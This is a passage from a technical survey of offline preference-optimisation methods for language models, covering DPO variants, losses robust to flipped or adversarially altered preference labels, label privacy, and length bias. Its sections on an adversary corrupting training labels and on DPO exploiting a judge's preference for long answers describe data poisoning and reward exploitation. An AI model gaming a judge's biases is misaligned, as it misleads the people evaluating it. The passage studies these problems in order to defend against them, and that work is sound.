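POWER-DL has the highest length-controlled win rate in every column of the earlier table, beating DPO by 4.5 to 13 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it beats DPO by 3.1 to 11.5 points, but χPO scores a point higher than POWER-DL after training on a model's own HelpSteer2 responses. Rashidinejad and Tian also report gains or stable results on tests of mathematics, truthfulness and instruction-following.

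SimPO is a useful comparison because it also averages log-probabilities over tokens and omits the reference policy, but it has no SFT term and no comparable guarantee. On HelpSteer2, its gain over DPO is about half of POWER-DL's 13-point lead. POWER without dynamic labels beats SimPO clearly in two columns and by 0.3 points in a third, but loses by 0.7 points in the fourth. Dynamic labels add 2.0 to 3.6 points in every column. A good deal of the large gains over DPO therefore comes from averaging over tokens, while the more consistent improvement comes from dynamic labels, whose theorem is the furthest from real training.

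### Choosing an offline method

A developer who samples response pairs from the reference policy can meet χPO's main data assumption. If the pairs come from a public data set generated by other models, χPO has no guarantee and its results have been inconsistent. PEPO and POWER-DL are then better candidates, though they involve slower generation or more settings to tune.

In the table, $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, and $C_{\mathcal R}$ is the version that compares errors across a reward class. The rates omit the factor that is exponential in the reward range. They also omit the complexity of the model class, except for the counts of prompts and responses that limit PEPO.

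| Method | Knowledge of the data source | Model class covered by the proof | Rate of the regret bound | Cost compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reference policy wrote the data | General | $\sqrt{\max_\pi C(\pi)/n}$ | – |
| DPO+SFT | Samples from a well-covered baseline, such as the preferred responses | Convex reward class | $(1+C_{\mathcal R}^2)/\sqrt n$ | Almost none |
| χPO | Reference policy wrote the data | General | $\sqrt{C/n}$ if $\beta$ suits the comparison policy, otherwise $C/\sqrt n$ | Almost none |
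| PEPO | None | Finite prompts and responses | $\sqrt{C\,\lvert\mathcal X\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^2/n}$ | Several adapters, slower generation, no single final model |
| POWER-DL | Samples from a well-covered baseline, such as the preferred responses | Reward class that permits the swap; dynamic labels analysed separately | $(1+C_{\mathcal R}^2)/\sqrt n$ | Target stored for each pair, two extra settings |

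Barla and colleagues note that no DPO-like method yet works for general policy classes without knowledge of the data source. DPO+SFT and POWER come close, since they need only samples from the baseline, but the swap remains an obstacle. Even when the data source is known, the proofs for χPO and DPO+SFT assume that the model class contains a policy that is optimal among all possible policies, which no one can verify for a network of fixed size.

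## Training on corrupted preference labels

The guarantees for χPO, PEPO and POWER-DL assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, which allows for honest disagreement but not for corruption. Methods for corrupted data add a noise model, which describes how labels go wrong, and change the loss to suit it. Labels may flip at random at a known rate, a few may be badly wrong, or an adversary may alter a fixed fraction of the data after inspecting it. A method that suits one of these cases can do badly in another, so a developer has to judge how the labels are corrupted before choosing a method.

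### Random flips at a known rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that each label is then flipped at random with the same probability $p$, which is below one half. Honest disagreement already leads 27% of labels to favour the worse of two responses that differ by 1 unit of reward, and a flip rate of 10% raises this to 32%.

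Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), corrects the loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. Let $m$ be the implicit-reward margin of a labelled pair and $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ its DPO loss. Reversing the label changes $m$ to $-m$. A fraction $1-p$ of labels survive and a fraction $p$ arrive reversed, so the corrected loss $f$ must satisfy

$$(1-p)\,f(m)+p\,f(-m)=\ell(m)$$

for every $m$. Writing the same equation for $-m$ gives a second condition, and solving the two together yields

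$$f(m)=\frac{(1-p)\,\ell(m)-p\,\ell(-m)}{1-2p}=\ell(m)-\frac{p}{1-2p}\,m.$$

The last step uses $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$. The correction is therefore a constant push towards larger margins, which makes up for the shrinkage that flips cause.

Label smoothing, an older remedy, shrinks the margin $m$ instead of enlarging it. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-p$, which gives the loss $(1-p)\,\ell(m)+p\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+p\,m$. The DPO version is called conservative DPO (cDPO). Suppose labellers prefer the better of two responses 90% of the time and $p=0.2$, so only 74% of the recorded labels favour it. With unlimited data, the three losses lead to different margins.

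| Loss | Modelled preference rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 90% | 2.20 |
| DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| cDPO | 64% | 0.59 |

Only rDPO recovers the true margin, but all three rank the responses correctly. With plentiful data, uniform random flips therefore shrink the learned margin without reversing the preference, and smoothing shrinks it further. Smoothing can still help when data are scarce, because it stops the model from assigning a probability of 1 to any single label.

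A developer could also keep maximum likelihood and include the flips in the predicted probability, $(1-p)\,\sigma(m)+p\,\sigma(-m)$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased because its average over flips differs from the DPO loss. With unlimited data, however, its minimum also lies at the true rate of 90%, so the bias affects the value of the loss but not the policy that minimises it.

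The corrected loss for a single pair falls without limit as the margin grows, so a model flexible enough to fit every label separately could push all margins towards infinity, including those of wrong labels. The proof rules this out by bounding the policy's weights. Overestimating the flip rate also inflates the margins. If the developer in the example assumes a rate of 25% instead of 20%, the learned margin rises from 2.2 to 3.9, and at an assumed rate of 30% there is no finite solution. Underestimating the rate is safer because the result lies between those of DPO and correctly tuned rDPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat the rate as known in the theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice.

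Their main guarantee covers log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ fixed features apart from the normaliser. If the data vary in every feature direction, regret against the optimal policy grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\beta\,(1-2p)}\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how well the data cover the worst-covered policy in the class and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve. Flips thus multiply the bound by $1/(1-2p)$, and a developer needs $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many pairs to make up for them. This is 1.6 times as many for a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times for 20% and 25 times for 40%.

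When the data do not vary in every direction, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' original error bound for rDPO has an extra term that shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, proved that rDPO achieves the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate in this case too. Both results assume fixed features. For neural networks, the original bound includes a term that does not vanish as the data grow.

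The researchers tested rDPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they kept only pairs with a clear difference in score before reversing 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO's average reward was 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. On the corrupted labels, DPO averaged 0.88 and cDPO, which uses label smoothing, averaged 0.83. With a separate reward model and PPO, the average was 0.94 with the correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with neither, so smoothing helped PPO but hurt DPO. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogue data, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and the flip rate set to 10%, rDPO improved the win rate over the SFT model by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%.

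The film-review test closely matches the theory's assumptions, since the flips were uniform and the researchers knew their rate. Real errors are less uniform, because labellers make more mistakes on confusing prompts and a single careless labeller may be responsible for many of them.

### A few badly wrong labels

When errors are concentrated in a small part of the data, a correction that treats all pairs alike is a poor fit. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead give every pair its own noise term $\delta_i$. The modelled probability of the observed label becomes $\sigma(m_i+\delta_i)$, so a large $\delta_i$ can account for a label that the reward contradicts. Their method, R³M, learns the noise terms together with the reward by minimising, for each pair,

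$$-\log\sigma(m_i+\delta_i)+\lambda\,|\delta_i|.$$

The second part is an L1 penalty, which keeps most noise terms at exactly zero. The same change works for a reward model or for DPO, where $m_i$ is the implicit-reward margin.

The best noise term for a given margin has a simple formula. A negative $\delta_i$ only makes the label less likely, so it never helps. For a positive one, setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(-(m_i+\delta_i))=\lambda$, and hence

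$$\delta_i=\max\{m_\lambda-m_i,\;0\},\qquad m_\lambda=\log\Big(\frac1\lambda-1\Big).$$

Substituting this back removes the noise terms altogether and leaves a loss that depends only on the margin:

$$L_\lambda(m)=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(m) & \text{if } m\ge m_\lambda,\\[2pt] -\log(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,(m_\lambda-m) & \text{if } m<m_\lambda.\end{cases}$$

This is the ordinary logistic loss above $m_\lambda$ and a straight line with slope $-\lambda$ below it, so the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to its margin never exceeds $\lambda$ in magnitude. With $\lambda=0.7$, the cap applies below a margin of −0.85, where the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label. With $\lambda=0.1$, it applies below +2.2, which includes many pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the label.

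The cap limits the damage from a wrong label. At a margin of 3, a wrong label has 20 times the gradient weight of a correct one under DPO. With the cap, the ratio falls to 15 for $\lambda=0.7$ and to 2 for $\lambda=0.1$.

A low cap also distorts what the model learns from honest labels, turning close calls into confident preferences. To recover the right margin $m$ from clean Bradley-Terry data, a loss must give a dissenting label $e^m$ times the weight of an agreeing one, and a low cap prevents this. Suppose honest labellers prefer one response 60% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 0.41. With unlimited data and $\lambda=0.1$, the capped loss gives a margin of 2.64, because it underweights the minority's labels as if they were mistakes. With $\lambda=0.7$, it gives the right margin for preference rates up to 70% and a moderately inflated margin above that (2.47 instead of 2.20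 at 90%).

#### The theorem and its choice of penalty

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for finite sets of prompts and responses. If $s$ of the $n$ labels have non-zero noise terms of bounded size, the mean squared error of the learned reward differences is at most

$$\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n}+\frac{C_0\,|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|}{n}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses and $C_0$ is a constant. The error vanishes as the data grow, provided that the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than $n$. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, $s/n$ stays constant and so does the bound.

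However, the theorem does not show that the noise terms help. It sets the penalty to $\lambda=1/n$ on a loss averaged over $n$ pairs, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 on each pair's own loss. The slope of the logistic loss never reaches 1, so the cap never takes effect and every noise term is zero. The estimator is therefore ordinary maximum likelihood, and the bound describes how well it tolerates rare errors.

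The bound also becomes very loose when labels are badly wrong. For a labeller to choose the worse response 95% of the time when the true difference is 3, the noise term must be 6, which multiplies $1/\gamma^2$ by about $e^{12}$, or 160,000. The theorem bounds only the error of the reward, so bounding regret requires a further step, such as the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues.

#### Tests on robots and language models

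The experiments give better support. Bukharin and colleagues first trained simulated robots on three tasks, with three kinds of labelling error at three levels each. Robots trained with R³M had a higher average return than those trained with the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 settings, although the two methods' spreads over ten runs often overlapped.

The most damaging errors reversed the labels of the pairs whose true rewards differed most. The table shows each return as a share of that achieved by a robot trained on the true reward.

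| Clearest pairs reversed | HalfCheetah, ordinary loss | HalfCheetah, R³M | Ant, ordinary loss | Ant, R³M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% of the data | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

R³M softens the decline but does not prevent the collapse at 25%. In the film-review test, by contrast, DPO kept most of its reward with 40% of labels reversed at random. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but theory also predicts that the harm depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

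In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained on dialogue and summarisation data with no added errors. Claude 3 Sonnet compared its answers to 800 test prompts with those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

| Method | Dialogue win rate | Summarisation win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| R³M with DPO | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| DPO after data filtering | 55.1% | 62.6% |
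| SLiC-HF (hinge loss) | 62.3% | 58.4% |

R³M's win rate is more than 4 points higher than DPO's on both tasks. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so this lead is suggestive, but R³M's lead over SLiC-HF on dialogue could be due to chance. R³M assigned a non-zero noise term to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summarisation pairs, and Claude agreed with the human label less often on those pairs. The share of labels flagged depends heavily on the method. The error-detection software of Pan and colleagues flagged 39% of the labels in the same family of dialogue data.

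### An adversary who alters part of the data

The strictest noise model makes no assumption about the pattern of errors. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let an adversary inspect the whole data set and then change the responses as well as the labels in any fraction $\alpha$ of it.

Their method fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights that best explain the most plausible fraction $1-\alpha$ of the pairs. It alternates between keeping the pairs that are most likely under the current weights and refitting the weights to those pairs, until the fit stops improving. Because the adversary may also have changed the responses, the method screens their features for outliers before fitting. A corruption-tolerant reinforcement-learning algorithm then finds a policy. If the data cover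 some directions poorly, the method also builds a confidence set around the fitted reward and chooses the policy pessimistically.

#### Why the error depends on coverage

The remaining error depends on whether the data have uniform coverage, which means that the compared responses differ in every feature direction. A short calculation for linear rewards and ordinary maximum likelihood shows why. Let $x_i$ be the feature difference in pair $i$, with length at most 1, and let $\Delta$ be the error in the estimated weights. If the adversary changes only labels and we ignore sampling error, then

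$$\gamma\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i^\top\Delta)^2\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{altered}}|x_i^\top\Delta|.$$

The left-hand side measures how strongly the whole data set resists a change in the weights, and the right-hand side measures how strongly the altered labels pull on the weights.

Under uniform coverage, the average on the left is at least $\xi\,\|\Delta\|^2$ for some positive $\xi$. The right-hand side is at most $\alpha\,\|\Delta\|$, so the error $\|\Delta\|$ is at most $\alpha/(\gamma\xi)$, which is proportional to $\alpha$. Without uniform coverage, we can bound only the error on the data itself. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most $\sqrt\alpha$ times the root-mean-square of $x_i^\top\Delta$, so this root-mean-square is at most $\sqrt\alpha/\gamma$.

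The square root arises because the adversary can concentrate on rare responses. If 1% of the pairs concern answers in verse, an adversary who controls 1% of the data can set all their labels. An error of 1 on those pairs alone is a root-mean-square error of only $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$ over the whole data set, but it affects every response of a policy that writes only verse.

Uniform coverage is hard to achieve with many features. Zhou and colleagues point out that $\xi$ cannot exceed $1/d$, so the bound is at least $d\alpha/\gamma$. With 100 features and 1% corruption, $d\alpha = 1$ and the bound is at least $1/\gamma$.

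#### Why more data does not help

When labels are flipped at random, the entire error bound shrinks as the data grow. Under the adversarial model, the number of altered pairs grows with the data, so part of the error remains. Suppose that honest labellers prefer response A to response B 49% of the time and an adversary can change 2% of the labels. By changing those labels to favour A, the adversary can make A win 51% of the time. Honest labellers who slightly prefer A would produce the same data, so no method can determine which response is better, however many labels there are.

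In that example, the adversary shifts the estimated difference in reward by only 0.08. Raising a preference rate from 95% to 97% also requires corrupting 2% of the labels, but it shifts the estimate by 0.53 because the logistic curve is flatter at those rates. This is why the bound includes a factor of $1/\gamma$.

Whether the square root is unavoidable remains an open question. According to Zhou and colleagues, the best known lower bound, which comes from reinforcement learning with observed rewards, grows only in proportion to $\alpha$.

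#### What trimming adds

Mandal and colleagues obtain an error of nearly $\alpha$ under uniform coverage. The error rises to $\alpha^{1/4}$ under a much weaker condition that concerns only the comparison policy, and a different coverage condition reduces it to $\sqrt\alpha$. Their theory covers linear rewards, and their own tests are grid-world simulations.

Zhou and colleagues show that trimming is unnecessary for these rates if the adversary can change only labels. Plain maximum likelihood then gives an error of $\alpha$ under uniform coverage and $\sqrt\alpha$ under the weaker condition, when combined with pessimism. The result extends to ordinary DPO with log-linear policies, but only under all-policy coverage. They also report an error in the 2024 proof by Mandal and colleagues, which omitted the factor $1/\gamma$. A version dated July 2026 does contain an exponential factor that depends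 on the size of the features.

In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several agents with different preferences and found the same dependence on $\alpha$. They kept the linear model partly because they knew of no corruption-robust maximum-likelihood method for preferences beyond generalised linear models, which include logistic regression.

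### SquareχPO and bounded losses

Language models need a guarantee that does not rely on fixed features. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, provide one by changing the loss in χPO, the method with the stronger penalty on probability ratios. Instead of the logarithm of the predicted probability, SquareχPO uses its squared distance from the label:

$$\big(\sigma(m)-z\big)^2,$$

where $m$ is χPO's clipped margin for one of the two responses, and $z$ is 1 if the labeller preferred that response and 0 otherwise. Forecasters know this as the Brier score. It never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic loss grows without limit as the model becomes more certain that a label is wrong.

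The table compares how strongly one labelled pair pushes its margin upwards under each loss in this section. A margin of −3 means that the model strongly disagrees with the label.

| Loss | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO, $p=0.1$ | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| rDPO, $p=0.1$ | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| R³M, $\lambda=0.7$ | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| R³M, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
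| Squared loss | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.004 |

Under DPO, a label to which the model assigns very low probability gets almost twice the gradient weight of one to which it assigns a probability of one half. Under the squared loss, it gets about a third of the weight of that even-odds label. As in DPO, the squared loss gives labels that contradict the model's preference $e^m$ times the weight of labels that agree with it, so it recovers the right margins from clean data. However, a confidently wrong model learns slowly from the labels that contradict it. rDPO gives wrong labels more weight than DPO does and relies on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh them.

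The theorem for SquareχPO uses a slightly weaker noise model, in which each label independently has a probability $\alpha$ of coming from an arbitrary bad source. It otherwise makes the same assumptions as the theorem for χPO, including that the reference policy generated the responses. With a suitable $\beta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;e^{2R}\,\frac VR\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt\alpha\right).$$

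This bound depends on single-policy coverage and holds for general policy classes. If the labels contain only random flips at a known rate, a rescaled version of the loss removes the $\sqrt\alpha$ term, and regret shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. However, for a reward range of 1, $V=2$, a comparison policy with $C=2$ and 1% corruption, the corruption term is about 2, twice the largest possible regret. The theorem shows how corruption and coverage combine, but it gives no useful guarantee at this level of corruption. Zhou and colleagues describe their experiments with the method as a proof of concept.

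### Privacy and the order of corruption

Some label noise is added deliberately to protect privacy. Preferences about health or money can reveal private information, so randomised response reverses each label with a known probability $p$ before the developer sees it. Anyone who reads a recorded label then cannot be sure what the labeller chose. Setting $p=1/(1+e^\epsilon)$ satisfies a common standard, local differential privacy with parameter $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=1$, $p$ is about 27%.

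Labels privatised by randomised response are flipped at random at a known rate $p$, so the correction in rDPO applies directly. The flips multiply the error bound by $c=1/(1-2p)$, which is 2.2 for $\epsilon=1$ and about 20 for $\epsilon=0.1$.

If some labels are also corrupt, the corruption has a larger effect when it happens after the privacy step than before it. With labels coded as +1 or −1, the random flips shrink each label's average by a factor of $c$, and the corrected loss compensates by multiplying the recorded labels by $c$. If an annotator reverses a label before the privacy step, the flips shrink the change and the correction restores it to its original size, but if an attacker reverses a recorded label afterwards, the correction multiplies the change by $c$.

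This difference appears in all of Zhou and colleagues' bounds. Without uniform coverage, the corruption term is proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$ if corruption happens before the labels are privatised and to $c\sqrt\alpha$ if it happens after. For SquareχPO, which has a weaker noise model, the terms are $\sqrt\alpha$ and $\sqrt{c\,\alpha}$. In both cases the developer can use the same loss without knowing the order. Stored private labels therefore need better protection against tampering than ordinary ones.

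Zhou and colleagues found similar results in a small experiment that trained GPT-2 Large on 1,697 synthetic pairs contrasting risky with cautious financial advice. rDPO did better when corruption came before the privacy step, and the gap widened as privacy became stricter. Their simulated corruption always made the label wrong, so the order changed the number of errors. For $\epsilon=1$ and $\alpha=10\%$, 32% of labels end up wrong if corruption comes first and 34% if it comes last. rDPO with deliberately added label flips also beat DPO when no privacy was required. The researchers suggest that the noise may limit overoptimisation, but the data set is too small to settle this.

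Privacy weakens the guarantee less if the developer may see the raw labels and only the trained model must not reveal them. For this case, Zhou and colleagues prove a bound in which the privacy factor is $1+1/\sqrt\epsilon$, and their method also protects prompts and responses. It chooses a policy at random, giving better-fitting policies a higher probability, which is not computationally feasible for a language model.

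### Filtering, relabelling and distributionally robust losses

Many developers remove suspicious pairs. Bukharin and colleagues tested filtering as a baseline. They trained a DPO model on all the data, kept the pairs whose learned margin exceeded a threshold, and trained a second model on those, which doubled the training compute. Filtering raised DPO's win rate by 5 points on summarisation and lowered it by 5 points on dialogue. R³M flagged far fewer pairs in the dialogue data, so the filter may have removed mostly good labels there.

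A filter that removes every label favouring the worse response also removes the evidence that a choice was close, so a model trained on the remaining labels becomes too confident. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with a flip rate of 10% and a true margin of 1, only 23% of these labels are flips, and the rest reflect annotators' real preferences. At a margin of 3, the share of flips is 69%.

By the same calculation, reversing a dissenting label is more likely to undo a flip than to falsify an honest vote only if $e^m>(1-p)/p$, which means a margin above 2.2 for a 10% flip rate. This rule requires the true margin, but a developer has only an estimate from a model trained on the corrupted data. If the errors are systematic, the model has learned them, and relabelling by its estimates will keep wrong labels and reverse right ones. Having a careful second reader check the flagged pairs avoids this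 circularity.

Distributionally robust losses guard against a range of data distributions close to the observed one, without specifying which labels are wrong. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to DPO. One of its experiments tests sensitivity to poor responses rather than reversed labels, by adding weak GPT-2 answers to the fine-tuning data for film reviews and leaving the preference data unchanged. DPO earned clearly less reward when it started from the resulting weaker model, though the rewards converged once the KL divergence exceeded 10. Correcting preference labels would not have fixed this drop in reward, because it came from the reference policy.

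## Penalising length

The methods for corrupted data look for individual labels that seem wrong. A general preference for long answers is harder to detect because it slightly shifts many close decisions without making any single label look like an outlier. It can still have a large effect. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained DPO models on two data sets whose preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 in dialogue, 38 against 35 in summaries). The trained models' answers were about twice as long. To correct this, they added a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount of reward for every token.

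### Length-regularised DPO

Let $|y|$ be the number of tokens in a response and $\omega$ the penalty per token. The new objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\omega|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the ordinary RLHF objective with the reward $r-\omega|y|$, so the same steps give its solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,(r(x,y)-\omega|y|)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

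Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\omega|y|+\beta\log Z(x)$. The labels reflect $r$, without the penalty, so $r$ goes into the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The normaliser cancels as before, which leaves

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\omega\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)\right].$$

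The length term acts as a penalty despite its plus sign. When the preferred response is longer, its length already explains part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the label. With $\omega=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, a pair's gradient weight at the start of training is 0.027 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer and 0.073 if it is 100 tokens shorter, compared with 0.05 under DPO.

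The loss is also identical to ordinary DPO with a reference policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\omega|y|/\beta}$. The penalty therefore leaves the labels unchanged and shifts the reference policy towards shorter answers. Its strength depends on the ratio $\omega/\beta$. With $\omega=0.0005$ and $\beta=0.05$, 100 extra tokens multiply a response's odds relative to an equally rewarded shorter one by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. With $\omega=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, 10 extra tokens have the same effect.

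Park and colleagues tested the loss on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to compare its answers with the preferred responses in the data. The length penalty brought answers close to the length of the SFT model's without significantly changing the win rate on dialogue or summaries. A weaker KL penalty (a smaller $\beta$) normally makes DPO's answers longer. With the length penalty, models trained at $\beta=0.05$ gave answers about as short as those of standard DPO models trained at $\beta=0.5$, and their win rates were nearly 20 points higher on dialogue and 15 on summaries.

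The penalty also changed how training progressed. On dialogue, DPO's answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked there. The penalised model kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. The researchers suggest that DPO quickly exploited the judge's bias towards long answers and then learned little else.

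They also found that DPO's length bias appears mainly in answers generated by the trained policy. Length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward on those answers, even in the penalised models, but had little or no correlation with implicit reward on the responses in the data. A check on held-out preference pairs would therefore not have detected the bias.

### What a proof can cover

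Proofs about length penalties concern the penalised objective. Let $L(\pi)$ be a policy's average response length, and leave out the KL term. A typical theorem then bounds the regret for $J_\omega(\pi)=J(\pi)-\omega L(\pi)$ by some number $\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for DPO-COV. Rearranging such a bound gives

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon+\omega\big(L(\pi_c)-L(\hat\pi)\big).$$

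With $\omega=0.0005$, a trained policy whose answers are 100 tokens shorter than the comparison policy's may have a true reward up to $0.05+\varepsilon$ lower. If its answers are 100 tokens longer, its true reward must be at least $0.05-\varepsilon$ higher. The theorem limits length only loosely, because if rewards range from 0 to 1, answers could in principle be 2,000 tokens longer and still satisfy it.

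For a fixed reward, a stronger length penalty always shortens the exact optimal policy's answers on average, unless they all have the same length. As the penalty weight $\omega$ increases, the average length falls at a rate equal to the variance of the length divided by $\beta$. If lengths are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a penalty weight of $\omega=0.0005$ with $\beta=0.05$ shortens the average answer by about 25 tokens.

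None of this removes a length bias from the learned reward. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave the bias in when they fit the reward, and penalise length only when choosing the policy. Suppose the reward behind the labels is $r^*=q+b|y|$, where $q$ is the quality a developer cares about and $b$ is the strength of the labellers' unwanted preference for length. The penalised objective then rewards $q+(b-\omega)|y|$, which equals $q$ only if $\omega=b$. The theorem still holds if $\omega$ is so large that the best policy writes almost nothing.

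### Useful detail or padding

The right value of $\omega$ cannot be determined from preference data without further assumptions. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with 200 tokens and B with 100, and labellers prefer A 73% of the time. The difference in reward is therefore 1. The extra 100 tokens in A may contain an explanation worth 1 unit, or they may be padding that labellers credit at 0.01 units per token regardless of content. Both explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more comparisons would not distinguish between them.

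The best policy depends on which account is correct. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy gives A and B equally often. Without a penalty, the trained policy almost always gives A, which is right if the extra text is useful but wastes 100 tokens if it is padding. With $\omega=0.01$, the policy gives each response half the time. If the extra text is useful, this lowers true reward by 0.5 units on average.

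More varied data help only partly. For any number $c$, adding $c|y|$ to $q$ and subtracting $c$ from $b$ leaves $r^*$ unchanged, so the labels determine the sum but not how it divides between quality and length. A developer could add filler to existing answers and ask labellers to compare the two versions. This would measure how labellers react to filler, but the developer would still have to judge that filler is worthless. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a method for removing length bias, acknowledges that people often value detailed answers and that some correlation between length and preference may be genuine.

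### Averaging over tokens

Because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, developers don't have to choose a price per token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the loss as

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a target margin that the preferred response should exceed.

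Averaging matters because a log-probability summed over tokens usually falls as a response gets longer. When the preferred response is longer, a loss based on sums has to inflate the probabilities of long text to rank that response first. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The "base" models started from the researchers' own fine-tuning, and the "instruct" models started from a developer's finished chat model.

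| Starting model | DPO | Length-regularised DPO | SimPO | SimPO without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | – |

Without averaging, SimPO does worse than DPO and produces long, repetitive text. The target margin also helps, since setting $\gamma=0$ lowers the first SimPO figure to 16.8%. Length-regularised DPO improves on DPO by at most 2.3 points and is slightly worse in one row.

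Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability. It was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO lies in between because dividing by the reference probability cancels part of the length effect. The correlation is a poor guide to how much a model writes, since DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. SimPO barely changed the length of the Llama instruct model's answers but lengthened a Gemma 2 model's by 17%.

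Padding can still raise a score that is averaged over tokens. Suppose a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −110, or −1.1 per token. Adding 100 highly predictable tokens at −0.1 each lowers the total to −120 but raises the average to −0.6. SimPO relies on the labels to penalise such answers, and no regret bound limits the damage if they don't.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps DPO's structure but changes how a response's likelihood enters the loss, so that verbosity has less influence. It reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter with better performance. It shows theoretically that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, which explains the verbosity, but it does not bound the regret of the corrected method.

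### Removing length from the reward model

In RLHF, developers can try to remove the bias from the reward model before training the policy. Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length. The sum of the two must predict the labels. A further loss,

$$\big|\rho(r^Q,|y|)\big|-\rho(r^L,|y|),$$

pushes the correlation $\rho$ between the quality score and length towards zero and the correlation between the length score and length towards one. Another term keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal. After training, the developer discards $r^L$ and optimises the policy against $r^Q$ alone.

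The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 22,000 human comparisons. The correlation between the quality score and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out pairs dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where labellers preferred the shorter response and fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where they preferred the longer one.

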